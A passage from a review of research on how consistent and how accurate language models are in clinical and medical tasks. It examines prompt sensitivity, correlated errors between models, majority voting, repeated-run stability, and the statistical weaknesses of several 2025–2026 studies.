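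In one task, the models read each summary and chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. Rewording the prompt changed GPT-5.4's choice on about one summary in eight, and the smaller model's on roughly three in ten. Switching between the two models with the same prompt changed the choice on nearly half. Murin therefore recommends fresh testing for each new model version.

On another task, the models recorded whether each of 17 findings was present, absent or not documented. The median kappa between prompts was about 0.69 for the smaller model and 0.68 for GPT-5.4. In a larger sample from the smaller model, more than two-thirds of the disagreements were between "absent" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were direct contradictions between "present" and "absent". When Murin merged "absent" with "not documented", the median kappa rose to 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.91 for GPT-5.4,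 so much of the apparent instability came from the distinction between those two options.

Murin interprets agreement between prompts as a measure of stability, not accuracy. High agreement means that another engineer could rewrite the prompt and get much the same data, but those data could still be wrong. During development, the questionnaire version of the prompt kept disagreeing with the other two on certain items, so an automated procedure rewrote it to match them more closely. The disagreements it targeted fell from 547 to 75. Nobody had checked whether the questionnaire version was right on those items, so the rewriting could have replaced correct answers with the other prompts' mistakes.

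Murin rules out random sampling as a cause of the disagreements because the temperature was zero. But Suzuki found that identical requests can still produce different outputs at that setting, so repeated runs would have provided a safer baseline.

### Components that matter only for some patients

An average over all cases can make a component look unimportant when some patients depend on it. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The full system matched the experts' answers 79.6% of the time, and five of its six variants scored between 79.2% and 79.6%. Removing a library of task-specific instructions lowered the score to 76.6%. Most of that loss came from the most complex questions, where the score fell from 65.1% to 53.3%. On the simplest questions it hardly changed (86.2% and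 86.0%).

*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of this pattern in HemaGuide, which recommends treatment for blood cancers. HemaGuide can use guideline flowcharts, more than 2,000 past tumour-board cases, published research and tools for interpreting genetic findings. The researchers ran 11 versions of the system on 15 cases, and two specialists compared each recommendation with the tumour board's decision. The base model alone matched the board on none of the cases, and the full system matched it on 13.

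The flowcharts alone were enough for all five cases that standard guidelines covered, but for only one of five more complex cases. Using past cases, published research and further processing instead of the flowcharts was enough for four of the five complex cases. A developer who tested only guideline cases would conclude that these other components add nothing. However, with only five cases of each kind, one changed recommendation moves a result by 20 percentage points.

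The base model's score of zero also reflects a strict standard, since a recommendation needed at least 8 of 10 points to count as a match. In a separate test on other cases, scored differently, the base model gpt-oss-120b typically gave 3.5 to 7.5 correct recommendations out of 15, depending on the type of cancer.

Zoller and colleagues also tested six base models on 45 cases, both alone and inside HemaGuide. Physicians who did not know which system had produced each recommendation rated it from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including how consistent it was over three runs. The average rating for gpt-oss-120b rose from 3.21 alone to 4.22 inside HemaGuide. The researchers describe a "stable but wrong" pattern in the models used alone, which repeated their recommendations reliably but often departed from the board's decision and overlooked details of the patient's history. Inside HemaGuide, the models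 matched the board's decisions better and made better use of the patient's history, while their consistency stayed high, so comparing consistency alone would have missed most of the benefit.

The gains were largest in smaller, openly available models. A component that a weak base model needs may add little to a strong one, so developers should repeat ablations whenever they replace the base model.

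## What does it show when different base models agree?

Two different base models usually share fewer mistakes than a full system and a variant of it, so their agreement is better evidence that an answer is right. But models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they made mistakes independently.

### Thirty-four models and one shared report

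Farajiamiri and colleagues gave 34 models 169 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026. Each model answered every question once without help and once with a report based on Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists. GPT-4o mini wrote one report per question, with a section on each answer option, and all 34 models received the same report.

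| Measure | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Median majority share | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Average share of models that were right | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Questions on which the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions the best single model got right | 148 | 154 |
| Questions on which at least 80% of models chose the same wrong answer | 1 | 3 |

The report made most models more accurate, especially the weak ones. Ministral-8B, a small model, went from 91 right answers to 128, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 4 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 6. But the panel's most common answer was right 149 times, down from 153, so the report seems mostly to have moved models that had disagreed to an answer the majority already gave. The drop could easily be chance. Even if the report had made four right majorities wrong and corrected none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125.

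A majority vote was right more often than any single model without the report, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right more often than the vote with it. The margins are only five questions, and picking the best model after seeing the scores makes it look better than it is. Still, one would expect this pattern if the report made the models less independent.

Models that rely on the same report can all make the same error. Suppose five models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, so that a majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. All five then receive a report that supports the right answer in 88% of cases, and they always follow it. Each model becomes 8 percentage points more accurate and the models always agree, but the vote is right only 88% of the time. Asking all five gives no more information than reading the report.

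Real models do not follow a report blindly, but a misleading one can cause many of them to make errors at once. On one question, the share of models that answered correctly fell by about three-quarters after they read the report. Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest varying the retrieved evidence, which would make it harder for one misleading report to affect every model.

Strong agreement nevertheless usually meant the answer was right in this study. At least 80% of the models chose the right answer on about 85 questions without the report and about 120 with it. A clinician who trusted only answers shared by at least 80% of the models would have been misled by roughly 1% of them without the report and 2% with it.

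The researchers describe two of the failures. Most models got one question wrong both with and without the report. It mentioned a biopsy showing that bowel cancer had spread to the patient's lung, and it described another lesion elsewhere. Most models answered that the cancer had spread to the chest wall, but the reference answer was a harmless lump of dead fat. The other question described blocked lung arteries in a patient with bone cancer who had just had major surgery. Most models chose a blood clot, the more common cause, but the reference answer was tumour fragments. The text left out the image features that would distinguish the two, so a radiologist who saw only the text might well have chosen the clot too.

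### How much of the correlation is built in?

Farajiamiri and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the majority share and the share of models that were right (0.87 with the report). This is weaker evidence that agreement tracks correctness than it appears, because the two shares are the same number whenever the majority is right. For example, if 30 of the 34 models choose the right answer, both shares are 30/34. The majority was right on 153 of the 169 questions, so only the other 16 can bring the correlation below 1.

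If agreement were unrelated to whether the majority was right, the 16 wrong majorities would be spread evenly over high and low majority shares, and the correlation would still be about 0.8. The reported 0.88 is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

A fairer test compares the majority shares of right and wrong majorities. The study has 104 case-based questions with four options each. When a question with a right majority is paired at random with one with a wrong majority, the right majority has the higher share in roughly 86% of pairs without the report and 89% with it. Guessing would give 50%, so agreement does help distinguish right majorities from wrong ones. However, the average share of wrong majorities also rose, from 0.50 without the report to 0.68 with it, while the average for right majorities rose only from 0.82 to 0.89.

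The published figures also contain errors. The remaining 65 questions are board-style, with five options. Where the majority answer to these was wrong, the study reports a median majority share of 0.15. This is impossible because when 34 models choose among five options, at least seven must choose the most common one, a share of at least 0.21. A share of 0.15 would require seven or more options.

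For one board-style question, the study lists majority shares of 0.12 and 0.06 and marks the majority as wrong. Elsewhere it reports that 19 of the 34 models were right without the report and 31 with it, which would mean the majority was right both times. For one of the case-based questions, the study marks a 59% majority as right, although only 11 models answered correctly. The totals of 153 and 149 are therefore approximate. The rise in average accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 is more reliable because it does not depend on how the researchers classified the majorities.

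Each model also answered only once per condition, so some of the disagreement between models may be run-to-run variation.

### Why do models from different companies share errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer, using published results for models from 2024 and earlier. On one leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. On another leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

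Some models share errors because developers often build new models by training existing ones further. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised this match rate by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. Half of the 34 models in the radiology study belong to or derive from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), so the panel provided far fewer than 34 independent answers.

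Developers do not always disclose that their models share an origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no stated connection between them. A hospital that bought both to get a second opinion would have had no way of knowing that the second model added almost nothing.

Unrelated models also learn from much of the same public text. If many websites repeat an outdated dose, many models will probably learn it. Their training data may even include the same medical exam questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer options from such questions, and the strongest models reconstructed one question in four. Models can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, so this does not prove that they had seen the questions before,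 but guessing probably does not explain the whole result.

The wrong options are another cause of agreement. Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt someone who half knows the subject, and an option that misleads one model is likely to mislead others. For the case-based radiology questions, GPT-4o and o3 drafted the wrong options and a radiologist reviewed them. Wrong options that language models generate as plausible answers may be particularly likely to mislead other language models.

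Clinicians usually ask questions without listing possible answers. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Questions without options also allow many more wrong answers, so match rates from multiple-choice tests may overstate how often different models would give a clinician the same wrong diagnosis.

### Do better models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the leaderboard with four options, the regression results imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies gave matching wrong answers about 60% of the time. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%.

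This is worrying because hospitals will want to combine the best models. But part of the pattern may come from the questions. Accurate models miss mainly hard questions, where one wrong option may be much closer to the truth than the others. Some reference answers are also wrong, so a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes but the faulty reference answers remain, so a growing proportion of the apparent shared errors will be cases where the models are right.

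In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer to seven questions on a test of more than 12,000. In six of the seven, the reference answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. But faulty questions probably don't explain most of the overlap in the models' errors. A typical pair of models both missed about 4,600 questions, and every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

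Questions that every model misses are also worth checking. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models on medical exams in September 2026, the newest being GPT-5.6 Luna, released that July. They took the questions that all twelve of their main models missed and inspected those on which at least eight had chosen the same answer. Such a list can include both shared errors and faulty reference answers, so clinicians would have to check each question.

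Other evidence on medical cases is mixed. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each model did worst, for models including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. For each pair of models, it divided the number of cases on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.24, which the study calls low, and it concludes that the failures are specific to each model. But 0.24 means that two models shared about 39 of their 100 worst cases, while chance would produce about 10 in a set of 1,000 cases. Most of a model's worst cases were still different from another model's, so asking a second model would often have helped.

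Shared errors also distort tests that use one model's answers as the reference. When Kim and colleagues scored models against a strong model's answers, weaker models looked more accurate than they were, because the mistakes they shared with the strong model counted as right. Models better than the strong model looked worse than they were. A hospital that checks a new base model against its current one has the same problem, since an improved model loses points wherever it corrects the old model's mistakes.

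### An experiment with independently written programs

Software engineers have tried to use agreement between programs as evidence of correctness since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several people independently write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting any output on which they matched, because working out the correct outputs was expensive. Developers who measure agreement between clinical models rely on much the same argument.

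Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every program on a million test cases, and even the worst was right on 99% of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases. The actual number was 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

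The students had not copied from each other, and each shared fault the researchers first analysed appeared in programs from both universities. The task had places where people tended to go wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

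Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, and they concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 69 programs written by AI coding agents from five vendors. For each programming language, Shape of Code compares the rate at which programs failed together to the rate expected if they failed independently.

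| Programs | Expected joint failures | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did. But in Pascal and Rust, the agents' programs failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with 10 times for the students' programs. The original paper printed the full specification, so the agents may also have learned from the same earlier solutions.

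### Can a majority vote beat the best model?

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* compares the majority vote of 15 models with each model's own answers on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The average model was right on about 75%, so if the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 98%.

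The vote lost partly because of shared errors, but also because the weakest model, Command R, had as much weight as Gemini despite being right on only 57.7% of questions. Giving more weight to the models that seem most reliable, as Rozza and colleagues did with their panel of small models, might have closed some of the gap.

The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 models choosing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

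Models of similar ability tended to give similar answers, whichever company made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Still, choosing models from different companies does not guarantee much diversity.

The radiology vote without the shared report did beat the best single model, so voting can help. A developer cannot assume that it will.

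Repeated answers from one model are even less independent than answers from different models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight answers from the same model all matched. On three question sets, between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set written to challenge experts, 79.0% were wrong. When asked again and given evidence against the unanimous answer, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. Such a challenge can therefore expose some repeated errors, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

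### What if there is no single right answer?

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 short ethical dilemmas, each with a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. Four came out in 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), and the fifth was the older and much smaller Llama-3-8B. The researchers deliberately set no reference answers.

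Each model answered every dilemma three times. All three answers matched on 85% to 100% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Pairs of runs from the same model agreed 90% to 100% of the time, while pairs of different models agreed 79.0% of the time (Fleiss' kappa = 0.55). Answers therefore varied more between models than between repeated runs of one model.

Much of that difference came from Llama-3-8B, which answered "yes" 16.7% of the time, compared with 38.9% to 44.4% for the others. On 19 of the 59 dilemmas that all five models answered, one model disagreed with the other four, and that model was Llama-3-8B in 13 of these cases. The published counts imply that the other four models agreed in about 86% to 88% of pairwise comparisons, close to the 90% agreement between repeated runs of DeepSeek-R1.

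Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all three runs of every dilemma, so it was comparison with other models, not repeated runs, that revealed it as the outlier. Without reference answers, these results don't show whether Llama-3-8B is too cautious or the other four are too permissive. Models may agree simply because they learned similar values from similar text and training methods. Mitsuyama and colleagues also found that models sometimes gave materially different reasons for the same answer.

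Disagreement between the models was also a poor guide to which dilemmas people find hard. Pairs of models agreed 75.3% of the time on cases the researchers had rated easy and 80.0% on those rated hard, although there were only eight of the latter.

The comparison shows how much a recommendation depends on the choice of model. A hospital that replaced GPT-5 with Llama-3-8B would get fewer than half as many "yes" answers to these dilemmas, even though each model would look stable when tested alone.

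## Are more consistent systems more accurate or safer?

When models differ widely in ability, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate. The answers that a single model repeats are also usually right more often than the ones it changes. A few researchers have tried to link consistency to mistakes that could harm patients, but there is much less evidence about this.

### Are the more consistent models more accurate?

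Accuracy and consistency are linked partly because accuracy limits how often a system's answers can differ between runs. As shown earlier, if each case has one right answer, the share of cases on which two runs differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If a system is right on 99% of cases in every run, any two runs can therefore differ on at most 2% of cases, while runs of a less accurate system can differ on more.

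| Accuracy of each run | Lowest possible agreement between two runs | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 40% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 99% | 98% | 100% |

If how often each model repeated its answers varied at random within the limits set by its accuracy, models with 50% accuracy would give the same answer twice on about 50% of cases on average, and models with 99% accuracy on about 99%. Consistency and accuracy would then be clearly correlated, even though consistency had not made any model accurate.

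*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* asked six models 150 medical exam questions ten times each. Its published averages imply a correlation of about 0.98 between accuracy and answer consistency, the share of runs that gave the same answer to a question. MedGemma, the most accurate model, was right 87% of the time with a consistency of 0.96, while OpenBioLLM, the least accurate, was right 55% of the time with a consistency of 0.73. Without OpenBioLLM, the correlation is still 0.94. The paper nevertheless warns that choosing models by consistency could favour ones with weakly grounded answers.

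Some of this correlation was unavoidable. If 87% of a model's answers are right, the most common answer to each question must account for at least 87% of its answers overall. MedGemma's consistency therefore had to be at least 0.87, while OpenBioLLM's could have been anywhere from 0.55 to 1.

A similar pattern appears across model sizes. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each question from a general-knowledge test ten times. They counted an answer as stable if the model gave it at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, three medium-sized models gave stable answers to 96% to 99% of questions and had an average accuracy of 70% to 83%. Three small models gave stable answers to 53% to 79% and had an average accuracy of 49% to 65%.

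Within each group, however, consistency predicted accuracy poorly. Mixtral was the most consistent medium-sized model but the least accurate. Among the small models, DeepSeek's 7B model gave stable answers to 74% of questions but was right only 49% of the time, while Llama 3 8B gave stable answers to 53% and was right 59% of the time. Hospitals usually choose between models of roughly similar ability, so these comparisons matter more to them than the overall trend.

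More consistent models can even be less accurate. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested models small enough to run on an ordinary computer on 200 questions from each of three medical question sets. Each question came in five styles: the original wording, formal language, plain language, a bare version, and one that told the model to act as a practising physician. Consistency was the share of styles that produced the model's most common answer. Among the four models trained to follow instructions, the ranking by consistency was nearly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy on all three sets.

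Gemma 2, the "reliably wrong" model mentioned earlier, shows that a model can be much more consistent than it is accurate. On US medical licensing questions, it gave the same response in all five styles for 127 of 200 questions, but its most common answer was right on only 80. It must have given the same wrong or unusable response all five times on at least 47 questions.

At the other extreme, Phi-3 Mini had the lowest consistency on those questions (0.698) but was right on 96 of them, one of the better results. Much of its inconsistency probably came from the style that made it act as a physician, where its accuracy was 26.5%, compared with 44.5% for the original wording. A low consistency score can therefore result from one poor wording, which a developer can avoid.

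Hariprasad describes consistency and accuracy as independent, but they were negatively correlated among these four models (between −0.85 and −0.95, depending on the question set). Four models are too few to establish a general rule in either direction. The models are also old and small, and were right on only 33% to 65% of questions, so they could consistently give the same wrong answer on many of them.

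### What happens when developers optimise for consistency?

Kolbeinsson, Timbie and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, tested this directly. Their system improves a prompt in rounds. In each round, a language model receives cases where the current prompt produced wrong or unstable answers and proposes new prompts, and the system keeps the best one. One version chose the most accurate prompt, while the other gave equal weight to accuracy and stability, with stability based on how often the answer changed when the prompt was paraphrased.

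The researchers tested three models on three tasks: judging whether a patient's chart supports an instruction, judging whether a model's response is correct, and finding the subtype of multiple sclerosis recorded in a note. Including stability lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, but it lowered accuracy in seven. On average, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points.

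The most striking case was Llama 4 Maverick on the chart task, where its flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6% while its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. Because the task is yes-or-no, the model's accuracy with the final prompt was little better than random guessing. The prompt could have produced this result by leading the model to give nearly every case the same answer, but the published figures do not show whether this happened. Each run used only 50 cases, so a single case changes accuracy by two percentage points, and some of the smaller losses could be due to chance.

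Kolbeinsson and colleagues also compared many prompts for a single model, Llama 3 70B. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, so choosing the most accurate prompt does not ensure a stable one. Across models, larger ones tended to be both more accurate and more stable.

### How can accuracy stay the same while the answers change?

*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tested six small medical models on 91 five-option questions written for specialists in children's hormone disorders. The best model answered 35% correctly. The study also ran the four best models on two computers with different versions of CUDA, the Nvidia software that runs calculations on graphics chips. The prompt was the same on both computers, and the models always picked the most likely token.

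| Model | Change in accuracy | Same answer on both computers |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | +4.4 points | 60% |
| Diabetica-o1 | −2.2 points | 63% |
| Diabetica-7B | +1.1 points | 75% |
| Meditron3-8B | +1.1 points | 45% |

Each question is worth 1.1 points, so the accuracies differed by at most four questions, yet Meditron3-8B changed its answer on more than half of the questions. Someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the effect of the new computer.

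D'Amario and colleagues attribute the changes to the CUDA versions. The two computers also had different graphics chips, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of software and hardware. Either could cause the rounding differences described earlier. These models write out their reasoning as well as an answer, so an early change of wording can lead to a different conclusion.

Such large changes were possible only because the models were so often wrong. A model that misses two-thirds of the questions can give a different wrong answer without affecting its score.

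Small changes in wording had a similar effect. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B answered 35% of questions correctly with each of two nearly identical prompts, but it gave the same answer with both prompts on only 64% of questions.

A more recent study, *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), changed the harness around a much stronger model. The harness is the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. The study used 750 cases built from real hospital records. In one type of case, the system must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record and answers "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous".

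Chatrath and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in three harnesses on 148 of the cases. Its accuracy was 66.2%, 62.8% and 66.9%, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The model generated more than four times as much text in one harness as in another. They conclude that, for this model, the choice of harness mainly affects cost.

The first two harnesses differed by only five right answers, but the published p-value of 0.46 implies that exactly one of them was right on 29 of the 148 cases (17 for one harness and 12 for the other). Ordinary run-to-run variation may explain much of this disagreement. Repeated runs of five other systems on these cases imply that exactly one of two runs of the same system is right on about 11% to 16% of cases, compared with 20% for the two harnesses.

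### Are a model's stable answers more often right?

D'Amario and colleagues also ran their models ten times at several temperatures. At a temperature of 0.3, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave the same answer in all ten runs to 25 questions and was right on 14 of them (56%), compared with 35% of all questions when it always picked the most likely token. For Diabetica-7B, 13 of 29 such answers were right (45%), compared with 30% overall. Repeated answers were therefore right more often, though roughly half were still wrong. This is a milder conclusion than the paper's, which was that high consistency does not indicate correctness.

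Even this advantage did not always hold. At the two higher temperatures, Diabetica-7B's unanimous answers were right in 9 of 29 cases, a rate no better than its overall accuracy. All these counts are small.

How much a stable answer means also depends on how easily the model changes its mind. Pinhanez and colleagues ran each model at several temperatures, with these results on the general-knowledge test:

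| Model and temperature | Questions with a stable answer | Stable answers that were right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, 1.0 | 11% | 94% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 82% |

Stability helped identify correct answers from the small Llama model. At a temperature of 1.0, the model gave stable answers to few questions, but nearly all of those answers were right. The larger Llama model was so stable that stability was almost no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. At a temperature of 0.3, it gave stable wrong answers to 18% of all questions, and these made up nearly all of its errors.

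Repetition becomes a less useful check as models become steadier, because fewer of their mistakes show up as changed answers. Raising the temperature restored some of this signal for Qwen with little loss of accuracy, but the model still gave stable wrong answers to 10% of the questions.

The newer systems in *CliniCARE-Bench* fall between these two Llama models. Chatrath and colleagues ran five of the newer systems three times each on the 148 cases. The last two columns here are calculated from their results.

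| System | Same verdict in all three runs | Same wrong verdict in all three | Right when all three matched | Right when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.7% | 15.5% | 81% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.0% | 13.5% | 82% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.4% | 15.5% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.4% | 18.9% | 76% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 20.9% | 70% | 41% |

Every system was far more accurate on cases where its three verdicts matched. This is the best evidence here that instability is a useful warning on individual cases. But 18% to 30% of the matching verdicts were wrong, and rerunning these cases would probably not have revealed most of the errors.

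Chatrath and colleagues describe the systems as mostly stably wrong rather than randomly wrong. In an average run, cases that received the same wrong verdict in all three runs accounted for 48% of GPT-5.5's errors and between 53% and 64% of the other systems' errors, so "mostly" is accurate for four of the five systems, but only narrowly. Three runs are also a lenient test of stability, because a system with an 80% chance of giving a particular wrong verdict would give it three times in a row about half the time.

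Three models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) produced the reference verdicts by majority vote, and clinicians decided the few cases on which all three differed. These models also appear in the table, and any mistake that two of them shared in the vote counts as the right answer. When clinicians checked a sample of 70 reference verdicts, they agreed with 64, including all 46 that had been unanimous but only 18 of the 24 that had split two to one. Some of the verdicts counted as stable errors are therefore probably correct, and some of those counted as stable successes are probably wrong.

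### Plotting accuracy against required consistency

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, propose a curve that shows how many multiple-choice questions a model gets right dependably. They put each question to the model ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and calculate the share of versions it answers correctly. For each minimum share, such as 70%, the curve shows the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly in at least that share of versions.

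The curve starts at 100%, because every question meets a minimum of zero, and falls as the minimum rises. At the right-hand end, only questions the model answered correctly in all ten orders still count.

Suppose two models both average 60% accuracy. The first answers all ten versions of 60% of the questions correctly and no version of the rest. Its curve drops to 60% as soon as the minimum is above zero and then stays flat. The second answers six of the ten versions of every question correctly. Its curve stays at 100% until the minimum passes 60% and then drops to zero. If the curves are drawn as steps, the area under each equals the average accuracy, so they differ only in shape.

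Results for real models on medical licensing questions show why the shape matters:

| Model | Average accuracy over ten orders | Right in all ten orders |
|---|---|---|
| MedLlama3 | 68.0% | 40.4% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 65.9% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2% | 26.9% |

Bio-Medical-Llama is about nine points more accurate on average than Llama 3 8B Instruct, but there are fewer questions that it gets right in every order. A clinician who asks each question once would get more right answers from Bio-Medical-Llama, while a developer who needs correct answers to a fixed set of questions under any layout might prefer Llama 3 8B Instruct.

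Cavalin and colleagues also combine the area and shape of the curve into a single index. Bio-Medical-Llama scores much better than Llama 3 8B Instruct on this index (0.42 versus 0.32), so anyone who looked only at the index would miss the reversal.

This consistency measure counts only correct answers. A model scores zero on a question whether it chooses the same wrong diagnosis ten times or a different wrong diagnosis each time. The measure therefore does not reward repeated errors, but it also cannot distinguish them from varying ones. It cannot replace reference answers because, like the scores in the NHS medication study, it requires them.

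### Does consistency predict harmful mistakes?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, report that more consistent models reproduce more clinical mistakes. They measured whether a model's work agrees with its own judgement of that work, which is a different kind of consistency from those discussed so far. For example, a model is asked to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then to answer the rewritten question. It is consistent if it chooses "none of the above".

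The researchers applied a set of such tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 491 concepts such as "drug–drug interaction". They adjusted the scores so that 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. For the clinical part, they used patient descriptions in which physicians had confirmed that a language model made a mistake. They measured how often each model made the same mistakes across 440 combinations of model and concept.

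A regression related these mistakes to consistency, adjusting for how accurately each model answered exam questions on the same concept. The coefficient for consistency was 1.116, so a model whose consistency is 0.2 higher than another's has about 1.25 times the odds of reproducing a mistake. If the less consistent model reproduced 50% of the mistakes, the more consistent one would reproduce about 56% (95% confidence interval from just above 50% to about 61%).

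The effect comes almost entirely from differences between the ten models, so the 440 combinations make the evidence look stronger than it is. After accounting for this clustering by model, Mancoridis and Hitzig report a p-value of 0.036. With so few models, statisticians often use a stricter reference distribution, which would raise the p-value to about 0.07. When the researchers compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a model was no more likely to make mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. With only ten models, other differences between them, such as their training, could explain the correlation.

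The result also depends heavily on one test, which checks whether a model will produce and then endorse a right answer with incomplete reasoning. Leaving this test out substantially weakened the association. Many of the confirmed mistakes in triage are omissions, such as advice that is broadly right but leaves out when to seek urgent care. A model that readily accepts incomplete work might score well on the test and also make these mistakes. In that case, the study would have found that lenient self-checking is dangerous, which is little evidence either way on whether stable answers are harmful. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

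The finding is still useful for systems in which a model checks its own advice. A model that approves its own advice may only be applying the same flawed standard twice.

### Do stable answers have worse reasons?

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* found that more consistent answers came with less faithful explanations, which is another reason to distrust stability. To measure faithfulness, the researchers had each model name five clinical concepts behind its answer, then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as influential if removing it changed the answer. On average, only 23.3% of the named concepts were influential.

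However, the published method includes no baseline for how often answers would have changed without any removal. The consistency scores give a minimum for this baseline. If a model departs from its most common answer in 27% of runs, two of its runs will differ at least 27% of the time. The table assumes that both experiments used the same temperature.

| Model | Answers that would change anyway (minimum) | Answers that changed after removing a concept |
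|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 33% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 13% |

OpenBioLLM appears more faithful than MedGemma, but it may just be less stable, because its entire score could be run-to-run variation. After a rough correction that subtracts the minimum from each score, the more consistent models tend to have higher scores, but six models are too few to establish that pattern.

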